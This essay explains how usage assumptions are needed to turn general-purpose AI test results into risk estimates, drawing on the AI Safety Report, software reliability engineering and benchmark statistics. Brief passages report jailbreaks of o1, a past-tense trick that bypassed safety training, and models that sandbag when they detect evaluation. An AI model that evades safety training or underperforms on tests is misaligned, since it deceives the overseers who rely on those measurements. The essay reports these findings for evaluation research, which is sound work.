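# What must be assumed about use to turn tests of general-purpose AI into risk estimates

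## Why test results alone do not give a risk figure

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. ChatGPT, for example, can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions. Developers test such systems before releasing them, and both developers and governments would like to use the results to estimate how much harm to expect. But the results only show how a system behaved on inputs that the testers chose. The amount of harm also depends on what people ask the system after its release, how often they ask, and what they do with the answers.

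*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) treats model tests as a necessary first step in assessing risk, but says that nobody can draw reliable quantitative conclusions about risk from these tests "without making strong assumptions about patterns of use in specific applications". Ninety-six experts wrote the report, a review of the science, with Bengio as chair and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN.

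Bengio gives two reasons why such assumptions are hard to justify. People can use a general-purpose system in so many contexts that its use is hard to predict. And some risks, such as bias and toxicity, are hard to specify objectively, so any definition depends on a questionable choice about what counts as "toxic" or "biased". He cites no study for the claim itself, but readers can check it by looking at what goes into a risk figure.

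A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. One bad output in a test is enough to show that a hazard exists, without any assumption about users. Estimating a risk requires a probability, so someone must also specify the pattern of use and the exposure. The pattern of use is who uses a system, for which tasks, in what wording and setting, and how often. Exposure is the number of uses, users or hours over which failures can occur.

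### The four layers of assessment

Bengio sorts the existing methods into four layers, following a pilot evaluation plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

In model testing, which comes first, testers score a model on tasks that stand in for real use, usually with a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, for instance, has 16 scenarios and seven metrics, including robustness and fairness. The result is a failure rate that, strictly speaking, describes only how the model did on those tasks. Bengio notes that small changes to a prompt can significantly change a model's performance, and that a language model can pass the bar exam without being able to write an effective legal brief.

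Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Red-teamers adapt their attacks to the system, so they find a wider range of problems than a fixed benchmark does. But their attacks are not a sample of ordinary use, so if 40 out of 100 succeed, we cannot infer what share of ordinary conversations will go wrong. A red team that finds nothing does not show how often failures occur either. Bengio warns that failing to find a category of risk does not make the risk unlikely. His example is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat system to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. Developers missed these in their initial testing, and users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release.

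Field testing assesses an AI system under conditions like those of normal use. One variant, the human uplift study, compares how well people do a task with and without the system, such as customer support or an operation in a cyberattack. This gets closer to consequences because it measures what people accomplish and not just what the model writes. However, researchers have to simulate ordinary conditions and choose a suitable measure of uplift, and Bengio lists both as open difficulties.

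Long-term impact assessment tracks a system's effects on people, organisations and society, for example on employment. Analysts struggle to trace a trend to any single cause because many other things change over the same years.

Bengio judges the four layers necessary but not sufficient. Researchers have not yet established how valid, reliable and practical each layer is, and they lack a good way to combine them. The second gap matters more for anyone who wants a number, because there is no obvious rule for turning the layers' different kinds of results into one figure. A benchmark produces a rate, a red team produces a list of successful attacks, an uplift study produces a difference between two groups of people, and an impact assessment produces a trend with several possible causes.

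In conventional risk management, analysts work out the causes, consequences and prevalence of a risk, ideally before the design is finished, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. In AI safety, as Bengio describes it, evaluators mostly run a battery of tests on a finished system and then translate the results into risk estimates. Evaluators make their assumptions about use during that translation.

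### The chain from test to risk

For one kind of use and one kind of failure, the translation is a multiplication:

expected harm = number of uses × failure probability per use × chance that a failure causes harm × severity of that harm

The second factor is the chance that a single use, drawn from a stated operational profile, ends in a defined failure. An operational profile is software engineers' term for a pattern of use written as a probability distribution. Model tests help estimate this factor but do little to help estimate the other three.

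| Factor | What a model test supplies | What somebody must still find out or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Nothing | How many people will use the system for this purpose, and how often |
| Failure probability per use | The failure rate on the testers' inputs | That users' inputs resemble the testers' inputs, in similar proportions |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | Nothing | Who receives the output, and whether they check it before acting |
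| Severity | Nothing | How bad the harm is, and in what unit to count it |

In an invented example, testers ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about drug doses and it gets 5 wrong, a failure rate of 0.5%. The number of users can be based on a real figure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users. The example assumes that exactly 700 million people use this one chatbot. If one in a thousand of them asks one dose question in a given week, the chatbot gets 700,000 questions and gives 3,500 wrong answers. If one wrong answer in a hundred leads to an injury, 35 people a week are harmed.

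Now suppose that only one user in ten thousand asks, and that only one wrong answer in a thousand leads to an injury, because most people read the packet. The same test result now gives 0.35 injuries a week. That is about 18 a year, compared with 1,820 under the earlier assumptions, and the test result cannot be used to choose between the two figures.

Both calculations also assume that the 0.5% error rate from the test holds in real use. Perhaps the testers' questions included the patient's age and weight, while worried parents leave out both. If the chatbot answers 5% of questions wrongly when those details are missing, and most real questions lack them, the figures rise about tenfold.

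A count of injuries is still not quite a risk figure, because a rash and liver failure each count as one. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

Bengio's second reason concerns a different step in this chain from the first. Testers must decide what counts as a failure before they can measure a failure rate. They can look up the right answer for a drug dose, but for toxicity they usually ask human annotators, and annotators from similar backgrounds may all overlook the same examples. So even the one factor that tests address can depend on a judgement that other people would make differently.

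Estimating the risk of a general-purpose system requires repeating the multiplication for every kind of use and every kind of failure and then adding up the results, but nobody has a full list of uses.

### A spam filter and a chatbot

For a spam filter, the operator can fill in most of the chain. The filter processes whatever arrives at the mail server and is meant to separate junk from real messages, so it can fail by letting junk through or by hiding a real message. To measure the failure probability, the operator takes a random sample of last month's mail, asks people to label it, runs the filter and counts the mistakes. Because the sample comes from actual use, the error rate in the test is an estimate of the error rate in use. The operator can get the number of messages from the server logs. The harm from hiding a real message varies, since it may be a newsletter or a job offer, but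 the operator can ask the people who lost one. The operator must still assume that next month's mail will look like last month's. Spammers work hard to make that false, but the operator can check by repeating the measurement every month.

Suppose a chatbot tells three people the same wrong dose for the same drug. The first is a novelist, who gives the line to a fictional doctor, and no one is hurt. The second is a nurse, who compares the answer with the patient's chart and probably catches the mistake. The third is a patient at home, who takes the dose. A benchmark that scores the text counts each answer as one error, even though the chance of harm differs. The conversation may not show this difference, because people often don't say why they are asking.

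The same chatbot, with the same failure rate and number of uses, can cause far more harm with some groups of users than with others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong answer has no chance of causing harm with a novelist, a 1 in 50 chance with a nurse and a 1 in 5 chance with a patient. If 1,000 wrong answers go to 800 novelists, 150 nurses and 50 patients, the expected number of harms is 13. If they go to 100 novelists, 200 nurses and 700 patients, it is 144.

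If a hospital put the same model into a tool that only its nurses could use, and only for questions about doses, it would know roughly who asks, what they ask and who checks the answers. It could also sample real questions, much as the mail operator samples mail. The phrase "in specific applications" in Bengio's sentence matters because assumptions about use are far easier to defend for one application than for a model that anyone can use for any purpose.

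### The "evaluation gap" of the 2026 edition

In the 2025 edition, Bengio used "evaluation gap" to mean that safety evaluations were less thorough than governance frameworks and the companies' own commitments required. A year later, Bengio and colleagues used it more broadly in their executive summary, to mean that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The 2025 claim was mainly about what one can infer from a test, and the 2026 edition adds cases in which that inference goes wrong.

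Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and models can reach the right answers by shortcuts, which inflates the score. Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in how often they make harmful errors. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. The researchers found these errors by experiment, so a better-chosen test can catch them before release, provided that somebody thinks of it. The conclusion Bengio and colleagues draw, that some harms surface only in deployment, therefore seems a little too strong.

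The 2026 edition also holds that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model can fail. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense, a simple change that is hard to think of in advance. In a medical study by Bhimani and colleagues, which is closer to practice, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers in the course of more than 300,000 interactions. Bengio and colleagues' account of the study does not say what share of the interactions went wrong, so it establishes that the hazard exists but not how often it occurs.

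Tests may also exaggerate a risk that depends on the system being competent, such as the risk that it helps an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that worked but still needed considerable human effort before anyone could use it in a real project. Adding a safety margin to every score would therefore not solve the problem, because one would not know whether to adjust the risk estimate up or down.

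The 2026 edition also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, and that in experiments some have performed below their abilities when under evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Even if a tester knew the pattern of use exactly and drew every test question from it, the measured failure rate could still be wrong, because the model might answer the same question differently in deployment.

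For the factors that model tests leave open, Bengio and colleagues point to real deployments, which show how different users interact with a system and what consequences result. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) draws the same lesson from older industries. It argues that evaluation made them safer because it tracked real-world risks, and that testing before release must be combined with monitoring afterwards. In one of its examples, a US Food and Drug Administration incident database contained medical device failures that fell along racial lines, and health officials drew on them for new guidelines on whom to include in device trials. Such records can improve the next round of tests, but they come too late to inform the decision to release the first device.

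## How software engineers turn tests into failure probabilities

Of the four factors that link tests to risk, tests help most with the failure probability per use. Engineers were estimating this probability for telephone software long before commercial chatbots. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, point out that all but the most trivial programs accept far more input combinations than a tester could run, and that an input that works may differ by a single bit from one that doesn't. They therefore treat the inputs as a population and draw a sample from it, as a pollster does with voters.

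Software engineers call a run of the program whose output departs from the requirements a failure, and the mistake in the code that causes it a fault. One fault can cause thousands of failures or none at all, depending on how often users supply the inputs that trigger it. To get a failure rate from a sample of runs, the tester therefore needs an operational profile, which describes how often users supply different inputs.

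Musa, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out a systematic way to build such a profile in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). He was partly motivated by the risk that managers would cut testing short when projects ran late. A team that tests in proportion to use will by then have at least spent most of its effort on the operations that customers use most.

### A profile for a telephone service

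*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives a complete profile for a service called Fone Follower, adapted from an AT&T project. Subscribers call in and enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times. The service forwards their voice and fax calls to those numbers. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail.

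To build the profile, the engineer first works out who or what can start an operation. For Fone Follower, the slide *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999) lists the subscriber and the telephone network, and the system can also start operations itself. The engineer then estimates how often each operation occurs. Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues (1992), in *Reliability Measurement*, advise developers to gather data on how customers used earlier versions, estimate the use of any new features, and check the result with the customer. The middle column below has Musa's figures, and the last column is simple arithmetic.

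| Operation | Probability | Expected number in 10,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 1,800 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 1,700 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 1,700 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 1,500 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 | 1,200 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 | 1,000 |
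| Audit of part of the number database | 0.009 | 90 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The profile needs only eleven rows because the service has only eleven operations. A tester who samples strictly from it will almost certainly never test recovery from a hardware failure. Musa therefore combines the profile with how critical each operation is, so that rare but critical operations can get extra tests.

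The frequencies were hard to get even in telephony. William Everett of AT&T Bell Laboratories, a panellist quoted by Sheldon and colleagues, said that some of his major difficulties came from not understanding how to model customers' use of software, rather than from gaps in the theory. *Input requirements needed to produce an operational profile* (Sandfoss and Meyer, 1997) describes building a profile for a new AT&T network-management system with little existing knowledge of the work it would support. On Musa's five-level scale of how thoroughly organisations apply these methods, only those at the top level measure the profile in the field. Those at the next three levels estimate it.

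### The formula

With a profile in hand, the failure probability is a weighted sum:

failure probability = Σ p(x) × F(x), summed over all inputs x

Here p(x) is the probability that the next use is input x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same formula for dangerous failures of safety systems. The program may always fail on the same inputs, but which inputs turn up is a matter of chance.

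As an invented example, suppose Fone Follower garbles every fax of more than 50 pages. If 15% of operations are fax calls and one fax in 300 is that long, the probability that an operation fails is 0.15 × 1/300, or 0.05%. For a law firm that runs the same code, but where half of operations are fax calls and one fax in ten is that long, the probability is 5%, a hundred times higher.

This example also reveals an assumption inside Musa's table. The formula runs over inputs and the table lists operations, and the fax row covers faxes of every length. A tester could allocate exactly 15% of the tests to fax calls, send a single page each time, and never find the fault. Matching the profile at the level of operations only gives the right answer if the tests within each operation also resemble real use. (For a language model, the same problem arises with the wording of a request.)

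### Looking for faults and estimating failure rates

Testers often aim instead to find faults that somebody can then fix, so they deliberately choose hard, odd or suspicious inputs. Zhao calls this debug testing. He contrasts it with acceptance testing, in which the tester treats the system as if it were already in service and estimates how often it will fail. He compares the two to a driving lesson and a driving test. In a lesson, the instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, so the share of failed attempts is a poor estimate of how well the learner drives on an ordinary day.

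Data that Ed Adams published in 1984 show how little a count of faults has to do with a failure rate. Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used software products over several years and traced each one to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprint his results with the faults sorted into eight classes by how often users ran into them. On average across the nine products, 33.4% of the faults belonged to the rarest class, in which a fault caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. (Such faults come to light at all only because many customers run the software. With 5,000 installations running all year, one of them will hit a given fault about once a year.)

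How much each class matters to a user is its share of the faults multiplied by how often one such fault causes a failure. The two classes whose faults cause failures least often accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures a typical user would meet, while the two whose faults cause failures most often accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. In Zhao's example, removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years lowers it by 0.2.

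Cobb and Mills conclude that testing in proportion to use is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as testing designed to cover every path through the code. I would not rely on that number, because they were promoting a development method built on usage testing and their calculation assumes that coverage tests are equally likely to find rare and frequent failures. Adams's data also don't distinguish failures by severity, so one of the 5,000-year faults could still matter most. But the basic result does not depend on the factor of 21, and it applies equally to a red team's list of successful attacks.

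### When every test passes

Acceptance testing often ends with no failures at all, which does not mean that the failure probability is zero. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from the profile and the system handles all of them correctly. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. To get a limit at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

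(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%. To support a claim of 1 failure in 100,000 uses, the tester needs about 300,000 clean tests.

The limit means that a system with a failure probability above 0.1% would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 3,000 of those tests. The true failure probability could be far lower, so the limit is not an estimate that the system fails once in a thousand uses. If some tests fail, the share that fail is an estimate of the failure probability, and a similar calculation gives a range around it.

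The calculation treats the tests as independent trials with the same chance of failure, and Zhao sets out what has to hold for that:

- The tests must come from the same profile as the future uses.
- Each test must be an independent draw. If 3,000 tests of a predictable program are really 100 inputs run 30 times each, the tester has 100 results, and the limit is about 3%.
- The system must stay the same, and start each test from the same state. If a developer changes the software after test 2,000, the earlier passes describe a program that no longer exists.
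- Whoever or whatever judges the outputs must recognise failures. If the judge misses half of them at random, the limit after a clean run doubles to 6/n.

Some practitioners thought the exercise was pointless because these conditions were so hard to meet. Ralph Brettschneider of Motorola, on the same panel as Everett, called confidence intervals around reliability predictions "almost valueless". He argued that software projects have so many sources of abnormal variation that an interval including them all would be too wide to use. That seems too harsh for a stable product with good records, and Brettschneider himself successfully used a simplified model to decide whether releases were ready. But the 3/n formula accounts only for random variation in which tests are drawn. If any of the four conditions fails, the limit does not include the resulting error.

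Testers can address the last three conditions themselves by choosing test cases at random, keeping the software unchanged and checking that the method for detecting failures is reliable. Whether future use will match the tested profile depends on people outside the laboratory.

### How far the answer moves when the profile is wrong

The total variation distance, d, is one measure of the gap between two profiles. It is half the sum, over all inputs, of the absolute difference between each input's probabilities under the two profiles. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the two profiles in the probability of any set of inputs. If testing is 85% voice calls and 15% faxes, real use is 75% voice calls and 25% faxes, and the profiles are otherwise alike, d is 0.10.

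The inputs on which a system fails are one such set, and the failure probability is the probability of that set. So the failure probability in use can differ from the failure probability in testing by at most d. Without knowing which inputs fail, we can't guarantee a smaller difference, because the failing inputs might be the set whose probability differs most between the two profiles.

For a very reliable system this is a severe result. Suppose testers have established a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the inputs they covered, and 99% of real use looks like those inputs. The other 1% is something they never tried. Write r for the failure rate on that untested part:

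failure rate in use = 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × r

The result is about 1 in 100,000 if r is 0 and about 1 in 100 if r is 1, a thousandfold range. The test data are compatible with every value in that range. Further testing of the same kind doesn't narrow it, because it only makes the estimate of the first term more precise, and that term is already tiny.

To make a useful claim again, the tester has to assume something about use or about the system. To keep the overall rate below 2 in 100,000, the untested part must fail no more than about once in 1,000 uses. That may well be true, but the tests did not show it. Alternatively, the tester could claim that the two profiles match to within 1 part in 100,000, so that almost no use falls outside the tests. By comparison, the seven largest entries in Musa's table have only two decimal places, so if he rounded them, the rounding alone could put the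 profile off by about 1.5 percentage points. Rarer failures require a more exact profile, unless the tester knows something about where the failures are.

If testers are wrong about how customers will use the software, their reliability estimate will probably be too high. Wohlin (1995), in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, points out that testers work hardest on the parts of a system they expect customers to use, so those parts end up with the fewest faults. If the expectation was wrong, customers spend more time in the less tested parts, and the software is less reliable than certified. Wohlin gives the example of a telephone exchange, where this is likely because the system has a long life and keeps acquiring new services.

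### Reweighting the results

The total variation limit uses no information about where failures occur, but tests usually provide some. If the testers recorded a failure rate for each kind of use, they can recombine those rates under a new profile without rerunning any tests. For example, suppose voice calls fail 0.1% of the time and fax calls 2%. With 85% voice and 15% fax, the overall failure rate is 0.385%. If use shifts to half and half, it becomes 1.05%. The distance d between the two profiles is 0.35, so the limit from d alone would allow a rise of 35 percentage points, while the actual rise is about 0.67 percentage points.

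The same idea can be applied to individual tests by weighting each result by the probability of its input in use divided by its probability in testing. Zhao notes that testers can then oversample the inputs most likely to fail and scale those failures down, which is called importance sampling. This lets them use one set of tests both to find faults and to estimate failure rates. It also corrects the distortion from Musa's extra tests of critical operations. Musa and Ackerman describe a cruder version with a single correction factor. In one of their projects, testers found failures faster than customers would because they avoided repeating similar cases, and the expected failure rate in operation was half the rate measured in testing.

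Reweighting works when the testers covered every kind of use and know how common each one is, both in the tests and in the field. It also assumes that the failure rate within each kind is the same in both, which raises the problem of the one-page faxes again. If the testers never tried some kind of use, they have no results to reweight, and calculating its weight would mean dividing by its share of the tests, which is zero.

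Thin coverage is nearly as bad. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tests involved adding a subscriber, and all 10 passed. While that operation makes up 0.1% of use, its failures hardly affect the overall failure rate. But ten passes only show, at 95% confidence, that the operation fails less than about 26% of the time. If a marketing campaign raises its share of use to 10%, it could add up to 2.6 percentage points to the overall rate, and the other 9,990 tests can't lower that limit because they tested other operations.

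Wohlin tries to fill this gap by estimating the faults that testing did not find. His method needs an estimate of how many faults each part of the system contained before testing, the location of every fault found since, the chance that using a faulty part triggers a failure, and the running time of each part. In his made-up example, four services contain an estimated 15 faults, testers find and fix 7, and the system meets its target of 50 time units between failures under the original profile. He then simulates a new profile with the 8 faults that should remain. The seven simulated intervals between failures range from 1 to 75.75 time units, and six are shorter than 50, so the system would miss its target. Wohlin says that only further trials can show whether the procedure's estimates match the reliability that users experience.

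### Bishop's rescaled bound

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, also uses knowledge of the program, but he doesn't need to know where the faults are. He starts from an earlier theory about software whose developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault makes a fraction λ of tests fail, the probability that it causes no failure in T tests and then causes one on the next is λ(1 − λ)^T. Faults with a large λ are likely to have been fixed already, and those with a small λ seldom cause failures, so this probability is highest at λ = 1/(T + 1). It is always below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With N faults in the program, the probability of failure on the next test is therefore below N/(eT). For 12 faults and 10,000 tests, this bound is about 0.04%.

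The bound holds whatever the profile, provided the profile doesn't change. Bishop's contribution is a factor for correcting it when it does. He divides the program into segments, which are stretches of code without branches, and compares how often each segment runs per use under the old and new profiles:

scale factor = Σ (segment's share of the code) × (its execution rate in use ÷ its execution rate in testing)

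Bishop's simplest example has three segments of ten lines each. The first always runs, and then the program runs one of the other two, branch A or branch B. Suppose testing sends 99% of runs down branch A and 1% down branch B, while real use splits evenly. Branch B then runs 50 times as often as in testing, and the bound for the whole program grows by a factor of 17. If testing had split evenly and real use had sent 99% of runs down one branch, the bound would not have changed. He calls an even test profile like this "fair", meaning that testers exercised each branch in proportion to the amount of code that depends on it.

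He tried the method on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor, running it 10,000 times on each of three sets of random inputs. One set was uniform, one clustered around central values (a normal distribution), and one clustered at the extremes.

| Inputs used in testing | Factor for the worse of the other two input sets | Calculated maximum for any profile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.21 | 6.6 |
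| Mostly extreme values | 6.17 | 10.0 |
| Mostly central values | 346 | 1,059 |

Tests on central values seldom reached the code that handles values near the limits, and 6 of the 140 executable segments never ran. With the 12 known faults in this program, a factor of 346 would raise the bound from about 0.04% to about 15%. Bishop also measured how often each known fault caused failures under each set of inputs. When he switched from central to uniform inputs, the calculated failure rate rose steeply but stayed within the rescaled bound. A second program, for antenna design, gave consistent results with 28 known faults. But he couldn't calculate a maximum for it because its recursion put no upper limit on how often a segment might run.

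Two programs provide little evidence for the method, and an engineer who uses it needs an estimate of the number of faults, the length of every segment, and each segment's execution rate in testing and in use. Calculating the maximum for any profile doesn't require the rates in use, but it does require a ceiling on how often each segment can run. Bishop also assumes that each fault sits in one segment, that it causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs, and that every line of code is equally likely to be faulty. He concedes that readers could view these assumptions as extreme. He also concedes that the factor is an average, so a program whose faults cluster in the worst segment would exceed it. He would still keep tests based on realistic use, and add tests for the segments that such use seldom reaches.

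Bishop's remaining assumption is that execution rates capture everything relevant about a profile. He admits that this is open to challenge, because the failure rate can change while the execution rates stay the same if the values passing through a segment shift towards those that trigger a fault. The assumption may be a tolerable simplification for a conventional program with many branches. But a large neural network runs much the same code on a request for a poem as on a question about a drug dose, and almost all of the difference is in the values. An engineer who counted how often each piece of code runs would therefore learn very little about how much a chatbot's use differed from its tests.

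## How the assumed mix of tasks and wordings changes the result

Counting which code runs reveals very little about how a chatbot is used, so testers have to describe its use by tasks and wordings. Most benchmark scores already imply such a description, although the benchmark's builders may never have thought of it that way.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on four benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 45.0% right on MBPP (basic Python problems), 49.3% on DS-1000 (data-science problems in Python), 90.0% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and 84.0% on RACE-H (multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level).

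The average of those four scores is 67.1% if each benchmark counts equally. If each question counts equally, the same answers average 81.2%, because the two reading benchmarks have far more questions than the two coding ones. The lower figure applies to someone who divides their tasks equally among the four kinds, and the higher one to someone whose tasks are 85% reading comprehension. A programmer who only asks for Python, half of it data science, would get a correct answer about 47% of the time. Each average is correct for its own mix of tasks, so anyone who quotes one as the model's success rate has assumed that mix.

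### Error bars and the population behind them

Error bars don't remove this assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that someone drew a benchmark's questions at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score then estimates the model's average over that population, and the standard error measures how far the luck of the draw is likely to have moved it. For answers that are simply right or wrong, with a share s correct out of n questions:

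standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, the interval runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%.

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. The reading benchmark RACE-H has 3,498 questions in 1,045 clusters, because several questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for the correlation between scores within a cluster. On Anthropic's models, it raised the standard error from 0.46 to 0.51 percentage points for RACE-H, and from 0.44 to 1.34 points for DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters.

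Miller also separates the luck of which questions were drawn from the randomness in a model's answers. Testers can reduce the second by asking each question K times and averaging:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance of an answer / K) / n

In his worked example, in which question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, repeating each question can remove at most two thirds of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and testers can reduce it only by adding more questions.

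With enough questions and repetition, the error bar shrinks towards zero around the average for the super-population, but that population need not resemble what users ask. If RACE-H had ten times as many passages, it would give a more precise estimate of how well a model does on school reading tests, but no more information about how well it helps someone with a tax form.

Miller notes that a score usually means little alone and is mainly useful for comparing models. He recommends using the difference between two models' scores on each question, which cancels some of the noise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. But comparisons can also depend on the mix. In the results of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini beat Claude Haiku 3.5 on BoolQ, 89.0% to 88.3%, but lost on RACE-H, 82.0% to 85.9%. Leaving sampling error aside, GPT-4o-mini is the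 better choice only if RACE-H questions make up less than about 15% of a mix of the two.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, models the structure of a set of evaluations more fully. It groups questions into subdomains, such as one kind of coding, and subdomains into domains. It then uses partial pooling, in which results in one subdomain also inform the estimates for related ones. It produces a probability distribution for the model's success rate instead of a single score.

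*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the HiBayES software and found that methods that ignore this structure gave biased estimates, which could make differences between models look significant when they weren't. NIST, the US standards institute, tested a related family of statistical models on real and simulated benchmark data. These models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but they relied on more assumptions about the data, some of which an analyst can check.

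Neither Miller nor Luettgau and colleagues include an operational profile, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out. Both take the dataset to represent use.

### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add the missing profile in a method called HIP-LLM (hierarchical imprecise probability for large language models). They define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn at random from a stated profile. A task may take several prompts if they all serve one goal. Each task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, so the method doesn't cover conversations that span several tasks, or agents whose earlier actions affect later ones.

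The assessor first divides the tasks into domains and subdomains. In the example, the domains are coding (MBPP and DS-1000) and reasoning (BoolQ and RACE-H). HIP-LLM treats domains as independent, so failures at coding don't change the estimate for reasoning. Within a domain, results in one subdomain do affect the estimates for the others, because subdomains are assumed to draw on the same skills.

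The assessor then estimates a success rate for each subdomain from its test results and from what the rest of the domain suggests. If the model gets C tasks right out of N, the domain's expected success rate is μ, and that expectation is worth ν observations, the average estimate is:

estimated success rate = (C + μ × ν) / (N + ν)

Suppose μ is 85%, ν is 50, and the model gets 6 out of 10 tasks right in some subdomain. The estimate is 81%, because ten tasks are weak evidence against the record of the domain. If it gets 600 out of 1,000 right, the estimate is 61%. (The full method doesn't fix μ and ν in advance. It gives each a probability distribution and updates it with the results.)

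Two experts may reasonably choose different starting beliefs for those distributions, so HIP-LLM accepts a range of starting beliefs and computes the answer for many points within it. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10, and the assessor's starting belief could count as one to three earlier heads and one to three earlier tails. The estimated chance of heads then runs from 4/14 to 6/14, or from 29% to 43%. After 300 heads in 1,000 flips, the same starting beliefs give a much narrower range, from 30.0% to 30.2%.

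Turning a belief about a language model into the right parameters is harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90% and holds this view about as firmly as if 30 to 100 observations supported it. But the parameter ranges they suggest for this assessor also allow an expected success rate as low as 67%.

Next come the weights for use. They play the same part as the probabilities in Musa's table, but at two levels:

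domain success rate = Σ (subdomain's share of the domain's use × subdomain's success rate)

model success rate = Σ (domain's share of all use × domain's success rate)

The assessor can enter each share as a fixed number or as a probability distribution, if the pattern of use is uncertain.

HIP-LLM gives a band of probability distributions for the success rate, or equivalently the failure probability, with one for each starting belief. It also gives a band for the chance of n successes in a row. If the success rate p were known exactly, this chance would be p^n. A model that succeeds on 85% of tasks has about a 20% chance of completing ten in a row and about a 4% chance of completing twenty.

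### Moving the weight between two reading tests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested how much the profile matters by varying the mix within the reasoning domain. They set RACE-H's share to 0.10, 0.517 and 0.90 and gave the rest to BoolQ. The middle value is RACE-H's share of the questions in the two datasets combined. They did this for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they list at 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, and for Sonnet 4.5, which they list at 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H.

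When RACE-H has a 10% share, GPT-4o's success rate is 0.9 × 90.9% + 0.1 × 55.2% = 87.3%. With the shares reversed, it is 58.8%. The other entries in this table come from the same arithmetic, with the scores treated as exact and the tasks as independent.

| Share of RACE-H | GPT-4o, one task | GPT-4o, ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one task | Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 26% | 89.4% | 33% |
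| 51.7% | 72.4% | 4% | 86.9% | 25% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 0.5% | 84.6% | 19% |

GPT-4o's failure probability rises from 12.7% in the first row to 41.2% in the last, and its chance of ten successes in a row falls by a factor of about fifty. HIP-LLM's bands for GPT-4o under the three profiles were clearly separate, while those for Sonnet 4.5 overlapped heavily.

With two kinds of task, the change in the success rate equals the change in one task's share of use multiplied by the gap between the two scores. GPT-4o's gap is 35.7 percentage points, so moving 80% of use from the higher-scoring kind of task to the other lowers its success rate by 28.6 points. Sonnet's gap is 6 points, so the same move lowers its rate by 4.8 points. A model with identical scores on both would not be affected. More tests would not shrink these differences, because they come from the mix and not from sampling error.

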